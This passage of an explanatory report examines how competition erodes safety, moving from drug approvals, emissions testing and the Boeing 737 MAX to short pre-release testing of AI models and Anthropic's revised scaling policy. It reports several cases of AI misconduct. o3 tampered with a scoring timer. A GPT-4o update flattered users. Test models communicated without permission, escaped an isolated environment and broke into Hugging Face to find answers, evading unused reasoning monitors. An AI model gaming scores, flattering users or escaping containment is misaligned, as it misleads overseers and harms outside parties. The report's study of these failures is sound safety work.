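Deadlines can also create time pressure, even without a rival. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can go on sale, agreed to deadlines for its reviews in exchange for fees from drug companies. It promised to decide on 90% of applications within a set time, which by 2008 was ten months for most drugs and six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* explains that by then the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, so the agency could lose staff if it missed the deadlines.

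Once drug reviews had deadlines, approvals began to cluster just before them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approvals had been unusually rare in the sixth month.

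Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had already reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that these last-minute approvals led to more safety problems. They counted drugs that later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", a severe warning on the label. The FDA objected that its own records showed no statistically significant difference, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, and it pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted to missing "four or five" warnings, but replied that the FDA's records had gaps too. He published corrected figures that July:

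| Version | Near the deadline | Other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, drugs approved 1993–2005 | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected, same years | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

The difference remained after the correction but was much smaller. The corrected percentages represent about 13 of 88 last-minute drugs and 11 of 226 others, so a few missing warnings could change the ratio considerably.

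The 2012 paper covers 337 drugs and adjusts for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. The first ratio would raise a 5% chance of a warning to about 15%. Companies were not significantly more likely to discontinue a dosage form of these drugs, a decision they often make because few doctors prescribe that form. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA has too little time near the deadline to settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

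Difficult applications may also be the ones still undecided at the deadline. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues compared last-minute drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) followed 222 treatments approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems of the rest, but those that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. Reviewers may finish quickly because the evidence is clear, so the length of a review is a poor measure of how rushed it was. The length of testing is likely to be a poor measure for AI models too.

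None of these studies shows that the deadlines were a mistake. A count of warnings and withdrawals leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

### Inspectors who compete for drivers

Drivers usually want their cars to pass exhaust tests, even though the public wants clean air. When private garages do the testing, drivers can choose the garage. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

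Nearby rivals can make it profitable for a garage to cheat on emissions tests. Suppose a customer's future business is worth $100 to the garage, and passing a dirty car carries an expected fine of $30. If there are few other garages, perhaps 10% of drivers leave after a failed test, so failing a dirty car costs the garage an average of $10, which is less than the fine. If several rivals are nearby and half of the drivers leave, failing the car costs $50 on average, and the garage does better by cheating.

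Bennett and colleagues argue that this is a particular danger where rules restrict price competition, because a garage that can't offer a cheaper test can still attract drivers with an easier one. The link between rivals and pass rates is a correlation, but customers do leave after a failed test, which is direct evidence that garages have a motive to be lenient.

### English hospitals under two kinds of competition

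Fixed prices seem to have had the opposite effect in English hospitals. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* describes how, in 2006, the National Health Service began to give every patient a choice of five hospitals and to pay hospitals fixed prices for treatment. The reform applied across England, but it increased competition more where patients had several hospitals within reach.

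Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, used this difference to study 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year. Where competition was more feasible, patients were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. The lower death rate makes it unlikely that hospitals were discharging patients too early.

Suppose the fixed price for a treatment is £3,000 and the treatment costs the hospital £2,600. With 1,000 patients, the hospital has £400,000 left over. Spending another £100 per patient on better nursing reduces this to £300,000 if no more patients come, so a hospital without rivals has no financial reason to do it. If the better care draws 500 patients away from other hospitals, the hospital has £450,000 left over, which is £50,000 more than it had before the extra spending.

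The effect of competition depends heavily on the rules, as an earlier reform shows. In the 1990s, local public agencies chose which hospitals to use and negotiated prices with them. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper compared places and years with more and less competition and found that competition appeared to worsen care, measured by deaths after heart attacks. Carol Propper co-wrote both studies, so the contrasting results don't come from rival groups of researchers. A likely explanation is that the agencies could see prices much more easily than death rates, so hospitals cut back on quality. But the two reforms also differed in who chose the hospital, so fixed prices may not explain the whole difference.

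Fixed prices push competitors to offer more of whatever else the person choosing wants. For the patients that was good treatment, but for the drivers it was a certificate, so fixed prices alone don't make competition safe.

### Airline profits and accidents

American airlines became free to set their own fares in the late 1970s, and critics worried that price wars would leave too little money for maintenance. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found some support for this concern. Across 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986, lower profits were associated with more accidents and minor incidents, particularly at the smaller ones.

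Still, accidents did not rise above their previous trend after deregulation. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that Rose projected the trend from 1955 to 1977 forward and found that actual accident rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to it or slightly below. Rose's two results are compatible. Deregulation removed controls on fares and routes but left government safety inspectors in place, and the projection can't show whether accidents would have fallen faster without the price wars.

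A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates the link between profits and safety. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goal, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% deviation from the goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. An airline just short of its profit goal might be tempted to spend a little less on safety to reach it, although the researcher doubts that managers do this consciously. If AI companies behave similarly, they may be most dangerous when they are just behind a rival and expect their next release to close the gap.

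### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a wrong reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had developed the plane to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of a popular jet. The official investigations found a mixture of causes, although many people see the crashes as a plain case of rivalry overriding safety.

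The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's five themes as production pressure, faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among the people checking the plane, and Boeing's influence over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Competition with Airbus falls mainly under production pressure.

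Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because developing a new plane would have taken years longer. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* quotes the committee's finding of "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The committee linked this pressure to cost-cutting and the effort to keep production on time. In WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max*, Representative Rick Larsen says senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

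Pilot training is the clearest link between the rivalry and MCAS. Airlines save money if pilots can move to a new version of a plane without simulator training, and Boeing made this a selling point. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required such training. Boeing therefore had a large financial incentive to present MCAS as a minor addition, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual.

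Some of the failures behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had causes other than competition. Boeing's engineers wrongly assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. One of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. On most of the planes, a software error also disabled an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors gave different readings. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell airlines until after the first crash. Indonesian investigators found further causes of that crash, including a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated and gaps in the airline's maintenance records.

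The FAA should have caught the design errors. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, a practice that Plane & Pilot calls nearly universal in manufacturing, and it sometimes sided with Boeing against its own specialists' recommendations. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's one-sentence summary of the crashes lists technical assumptions, a lack of transparency and weak oversight as causes, but does not mention Airbus.

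Some of these failures are hard to attribute to a single cause. Boeing may have kept its assumption about pilots partly because a more cautious one would have required more training. But rivalry alone can't explain the crashes, since Airbus competed in the same market and its A320neo had no comparable crashes. Boeing had more to gain from cutting corners because of the rivalry, and weak oversight failed to catch its mistakes.

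Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid a crash, and the United States grounded the MAX for 20 months after the second crash. Fear of such losses restrains a company only if its managers believe the danger is real. They are less likely to discover it if employees conceal bad news or the schedule leaves no time to look for it.

### Which cases AI resembles

The cases differ in what buyers or other judges could see, whether prices were fixed and how much it mattered to be first.

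| Case | Could those choosing judge quality or safety? | Fixed prices? | Did being first matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, from published scores | No prices | Yes | Faster and worse work |
| Exhaust tests | Yes, but drivers preferred leniency | Restricted in some places | No | More cars passed |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Probably not well | No | No | More heart-attack deaths |
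| English hospitals after 2006 | Probably in part | Yes | No | Fewer deaths |
| US airlines after deregulation | Hardly | No | No | Accidents stayed near their trend |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Hardly | No | Yes, for airlines' orders | Two crashes, with several causes |

AI customers soon notice some faults, such as mistakes in their bookkeeping, and competition to reduce those faults could work as it did in the hospitals after 2006. For protection against misuse, the effect of competition is closer to its effect on the exhaust test, because some customers prefer a model that refuses fewer requests and the people whom misuse could harm have no say in that choice.

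Fixed prices seem to have helped in the hospitals, but AI companies set their own. Fixing AI prices would probably not make AI safer, because companies would compete harder on capability and convenience, which customers can see, and perhaps on leniency too.

Arriving first matters in AI, although people disagree about how much. The protein races suggest that even a fairly modest prize can make people hurry. They also suggest that publishing safety scores won't stop the hurrying if the credit still goes to whoever finishes first, since scientists hurried even though every structure in the Protein Data Bank had quality scores that other scientists could read.

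Of these features, independent inspection is the one governments could change most directly. AI developers do much of their own testing, as Boeing did, and employ many of the people who understand the models best, so regulators may be tempted to delegate inspection to them. Outside auditors help less if the company can choose them, because an auditor who might lose the contract has a reason to be lenient, just as a garage does when it might lose a driver's business. The FDA's last-minute approvals suggest that even independent inspectors need to be able to delay a launch to finish their review.

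## How long AI models are tested before release

An AI company usually decides for itself when a model has had enough testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, its 2023 flagship model, but had given some testers only days with o3, a far more capable model. People involved blamed competition. That is plausible, but a company can also keep testing short for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

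### What testers do with the time

Before anyone can test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, specialists have to design tasks that resemble the real work and decide which answers would be dangerously helpful. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios and score how useful the model's advice was, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

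Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do. OpenAI gave these experts a version that answers any request, because a determined criminal might find a way around the refusals that ordinary users should get when they ask for something dangerous. Testers can also connect a model to other tools. Andrew White, a chemist who tested GPT-4, gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it, White told the Financial Times (2023). A tester who only typed questions into GPT-4 might have missed this. OpenAI used the finding to block such answers before the wider release.

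Testers also need to check the results. METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by changing the timer, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have overestimated o3's programming skill and missed its cheating.

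Finally, the developer fixes the problems testers found and tests again, since a fix can fail or cause a new problem. Retesting also matters because outside testers often work on a checkpoint (a snapshot of the model saved during training), and the released version may behave differently.

### From six months to a few days

The Financial Times based its report on OpenAI's reduced safety testing on eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the reduction "reckless", quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

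They also said that OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialised data, such as biology, but had done this only with older and weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for anything newer. This is better evidence of reduced testing than the number of days spent on it, because a company can run the same tests in less time.

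OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning tests.

The figures of six months for GPT-4 and a few days for o3 are not fully comparable. The whole outside test team worked on GPT-4 for six months, but OpenAI did not say how long each member had access. The few days for o3 are the time that some individual testers had. METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini spanned 15 days. Even so, the GPT-4 team had enough time to find dangerous abilities that came to light only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

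*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that companies and testers have published. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it. It leaves out the many models for which nobody gave a duration, so it may not be typical of the industry. The table shows most of the list's entries from 2024 onwards, with OpenAI's own figure for o3. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

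| Model | Released | Outside testers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's outside test team | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days or less |
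| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR confirms that it received its checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the release. Its time with OpenAI's models later grew to three weeks for GPT-5, although competition hardly eased in those months. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models shrank. The published times since 2024 show no steady decline, but nearly all are short. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks, and the institute had 3 business days for Opus 4.6.

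In at least one case, a lack of time seems to have prevented a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

The time between test results and release also matters. METR delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before OpenAI released the model. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI could still have called off the launch, but it could hardly have retrained the model and repeated three weeks of testing without delaying the release.

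Google and xAI reported giving outside testers longer access than OpenAI did. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked companies what was the longest period of continuous access they gave any outside tester before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. But neither Google nor xAI named its testers, so outsiders cannot ask them how they used the time. The institute found no mention of outside safety testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

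Longer testing would not solve every problem, because a model that deliberately hid its abilities might pass a long test as easily as a short one. According to OpenAI's summary, METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but warned that testing a model only after training gives limited assurance.

### Did competition shorten the tests?

A new kind of test takes longest the first time. Suppose specialists need eight weeks to write a set of biology tasks and two days to run a model through them. Testing the next model takes only two days and is just as thorough. This supports OpenAI's point about automation, as long as the new model has the same kinds of ability as the old one. If it can do something new, such as work on its own for hours, the old tasks won't measure how dangerous that is, and someone has to write new ones.

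Models also come out more often, and many differ only slightly from the last. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within 129 days. If each had been tested for six months, Opus 4.6 would have been ready before Sonnet 4.5's tests ended. The European code exempts models from outside testing if they have already been proven comparably safe. This is reasonable for a single small update, but several can add up to a large change, even if none seems to need a long test. Competition may be causing the frequent releases, so the similarity between models doesn't rule it out as a cause of shorter testing.

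The claim about OpenAI's motive comes from anonymous people. OpenAI's outside testers sign confidentiality agreements and need the company's approval to publish anything about unreleased models, so they may have had little choice but to speak anonymously. We still can't tell how many of the eight knew why OpenAI had set its schedule, rather than just how little time they had been given.

A company may skip a pre-release test for reasons unrelated to speed. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access, and UK officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic didn't explain the decision. Around the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before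 releasing it.

Comparing planned and actual release dates could provide better evidence. Suppose a company plans 28 days of testing before a launch on 30 June. A rival then announces a launch for 15 June, and the company releases its own model on 14 June after 12 days of testing. If this happened repeatedly, and companies kept to their plans when rivals announced nothing, competition would be the likely cause of the shorter testing. However, outsiders normally see only the actual release date.

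OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had tested the model, which suggests that the company set the launch date before it knew the results. Such a date puts testers under the kind of pressure that FDA reviewers faced near their deadlines. A company might choose the date because of a rival, but it might also choose it to fit a conference or its own sales plan.

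Researchers also lack a comparison group of developers with little reason to race, like the publicly funded teams in Hill and Stein's study of proteins. The closest substitute would be to compare a company's releases when it was well ahead with its releases when a rival was close. The models would have to be about equally novel, because less novel models may need fewer new tests, and the shorter testing could be mistaken for the effect of a rival.

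### Releasing early to find faults

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. In it, OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that its tests can't catch everything, and that for subtle problems such as changes in tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems". It does not extend this argument to the most serious risks it knows about, such as biological weapons, for which it says it tests extensively before launch.

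OpenAI tested the update with sets of questions on mathematics, coding and conversation, checked it for dangerous answers, and had staff talk to it. It then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The automated tests looked good. Some of the staff said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it launched the update because the users liked it.

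OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, 2025. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong with the model, which was flattering people and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

Iterative deployment worked in one respect, because wide use revealed within days what the tests had missed. However, the trial with a small number of users was also a form of early release, and its results had been misleading. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this contributed to the flattery. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so their ratings were a poor way to detect a model that was too agreeable.

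A longer test would have helped only if someone had used the time to investigate the staff's doubts. The main mistake was in judging what justified a delay, and OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even if the measurements look good. Its account doesn't mention competitors, but a company that competes for users has a reason to give users' approval more weight than an expert's unease.

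### Harms that an update can't undo

OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers and still had the old version. It couldn't take back what the model had already told people, many of whom were using it for personal advice. A company should therefore test a model more before release when a fault could do more harm before someone noticed and corrected it.

Suppose a new model gives its users 10 units of benefit a day, and there is a 20% chance it has a fault that two more weeks of testing would find. Waiting those two weeks would lose users 140 units of benefit. If the fault causes 100 units of harm a day and the company would otherwise fix it five days after release, waiting prevents an expected harm of 100 units (0.2 × 5 × 100), so it is better to release the model now. If the fix would take 30 days, waiting prevents an expected harm of 600 units, so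 it is better to wait.

Some faults take much longer to notice than flattery did. Someone who uses a model to help make a weapon has no reason to report it, and a business may not discover for months that a model has been inserting insecure code into its software. Correcting the model does not take back the weapon instructions or remove the insecure code, and it cannot undo the harm if either has already led to an epidemic or an attack on a power grid.

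Because nobody can recall open weights once they are released, OpenAI first fine-tuned its open-weights model gpt-oss as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach a dangerous level of ability in biology or hacking. Outside specialists spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed some of the tests on their advice. The specialists didn't repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and skills to do so.

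### Use inside the company

A developer's staff often start using a model long before customers do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their safety tests of GPT-5 after it was in broad use inside the company. xAI said its outside tests finished before broad internal use.

Competition gives companies a reason to use a model internally before they release it, because a model that writes code and runs experiments can help build the next one. Testing before release doesn't protect anyone from harm the model causes during this internal use. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and reports him saying that companies have often not switched on their safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that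 its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case happened that July. While OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, the models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring longer tests before release would not have applied to it.

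OpenAI (2026) said it had left safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is normal in such tests, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But it can make thorough testing dangerous, and the test environment has to be more secure as models get better at hacking.

The aim of measuring the models' full ability doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the tests. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

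OpenAI also missed earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw the AI agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal system. The security team repaired it and testing resumed within days, but the people leading the repair didn't know the agents had been communicating. The agents found new ways to communicate and had broken into Hugging Face by July 11. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests.

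OpenAI may have restarted the tests so soon because it was in a hurry, or because it believed it had fixed an ordinary security problem. It puts the blame on weak procedures for passing on warnings, and doesn't say whether pressure to keep up with rivals played a part. It later slowed its work for safety, introducing stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", pausing some training and keeping its largest planned run on hold.

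In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Bonta claims that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It wants a court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices. Losing those profits would reduce what a company can gain by moving too fast, even if nobody could calculate the cost of the damage.

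OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The problem could be this common because it is technically hard, or because all the labs are under the same pressure to hurry. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal documents, they may show how OpenAI planned its tests, who wanted more time, and what reasons managers gave for going ahead.

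## Safety pledges and voluntary slowdowns at AI companies

A company that waits until just before a launch to decide how much safety work is enough has a reason to settle for less. A safety framework should help, because the company sets the required safeguards before a launch is at stake. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. It still delayed training its next model in November.

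### The 2023 promise and its escape clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards. These sets are numbered, and Level 3 includes software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and better protection against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters). Anthropic would have to pause if it couldn't get the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level.

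According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog, the original policy made only a narrow exception for rivals. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

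The exception for a capable rival with weaker safeguards was wider than the one for a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe, because such rivals are common in a competitive industry and such bad actors are rare. The wider exception was in a footnote, so people who knew only about the promise to pause would have thought it much firmer than it was.

The policy still affected what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed staff to build better filters against weapons content, and the company switched on its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. The promise to pause mattered more for the higher levels, which Anthropic had left mostly undefined and which were likely to cost far more.

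### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic published Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It justified removing the promise mainly by arguing that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. In its view, if it stopped while others continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and the danger might grow.

This argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place, and the company is not a neutral judge of that. Other labs can reason the same way. If three labs each believe the other two are less responsible, none of them will stop, even if all three think the work is too dangerous.

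Anthropic's other reasons have less to do with rivals. It has found it hard to tell whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but these results don't show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, especially since stronger models are available by the time such a trial ends. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national-security agencies.

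A developer without rivals could deal with these problems by finishing the trial before it built anything stronger, or by holding back until governments helped with security. Under competition, that wait would let rivals get ahead, so a scientific difficulty becomes a reason to carry on.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't reached the next threshold, because declaring that it had could force the company to pay for expensive safeguards or to pause. Williams and Freund take this concern seriously. The same problem would affect any rule that places heavy burdens on a company based on its own test results.

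### How rivals count under the new terms

In Version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own commitments, which hold whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for all leading developers. It commits to keeping its Level 3 protections. It now only recommends protecting model weights against theft by hostile states and, at certain levels of capability, giving a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

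One list covers the precautions Anthropic will take alone, and the other covers those it would like all companies to take together. The difference between them is close to Anthropic's own description of its bias toward speed. It may exaggerate that bias, since Anthropic can recommend an expensive safeguard without bearing the expense until somebody requires it.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to plan for strong future safeguards by default, which it could lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If competitors stay careless, both approaches could leave Anthropic with the same safeguards, but only the old one required it to decide to lower its standards. Anthropic does have to discuss the gap between its safeguards and its recommendations in the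 Risk Reports it will publish every three to six months. These reports also cover models that only staff use, if Anthropic thinks they add significant risk.

A rival can also raise Anthropic's safety standards. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it is more effective and the cost is comparable. This should help improvements spread when they are easy to adopt. The promise is much less useful for safeguards that require months of delay, which competition is most likely to make companies skimp on.

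Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from other companies' models. If it does, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report. If five developers each release a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that its model adds only about 2 percentage points to the existing risk, but the combined chance is nearly 10%.

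The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in the second version of Anthropic's policy, under which a rival only had to be about to pass a threshold.

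Even so, one careless company could lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose two labs have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 6. Both careful labs could reduce theirs to 7 and still be more protective than the third. The more dangerous the third lab's model is, the more easily the others can argue that weakening their own safeguards makes little difference.

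### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Critics complain that the company let people believe this commitment was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. He and the critics disagree about how strong that promise had been. The footnote supports Anthropic on the wording, but Williams and Freund find that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

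Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either paused, which would have meant falling behind, or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers. Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they lost less from the change than people who had relied on the promise.

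Critics still have several objections. If Anthropic publishes a report that calls the risk too high and releases the model anyway, the public will react much less than it would to a broken promise. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. It could have made inexpensive commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff. And if no company can be careful alone, as Anthropic argues, it should have lobbied harder for rules that bind every company.

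The change also makes the next pledge less useful. A pledge can reduce racing only if rivals believe it, and they have now seen the most safety-minded company rewrite its pledge before the demanding part took effect.

### Did rivals race to the top?

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a race to the top, in which other companies copied its safeguards and governments later made them law. Amodei says that Anthropic also influences other companies through recruits and published safety methods, and that customers and the media sometimes push those companies to adopt its practices. He argues that Anthropic has more influence if it is the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

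The frameworks did spread. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that now have one. Some companies also added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the frameworks. But some companies might have published frameworks without Anthropic's example, because 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

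Exceptions tied to rivals' behaviour spread too. Anthropic widened its own in October 2024. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on what others did. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. In 2026 Anthropic split its policy into commitments and recommendations, so on this point it followed Google at least as much as it led. The companies may have copied each other, or each may have decided independently that an unconditional promise was risky.

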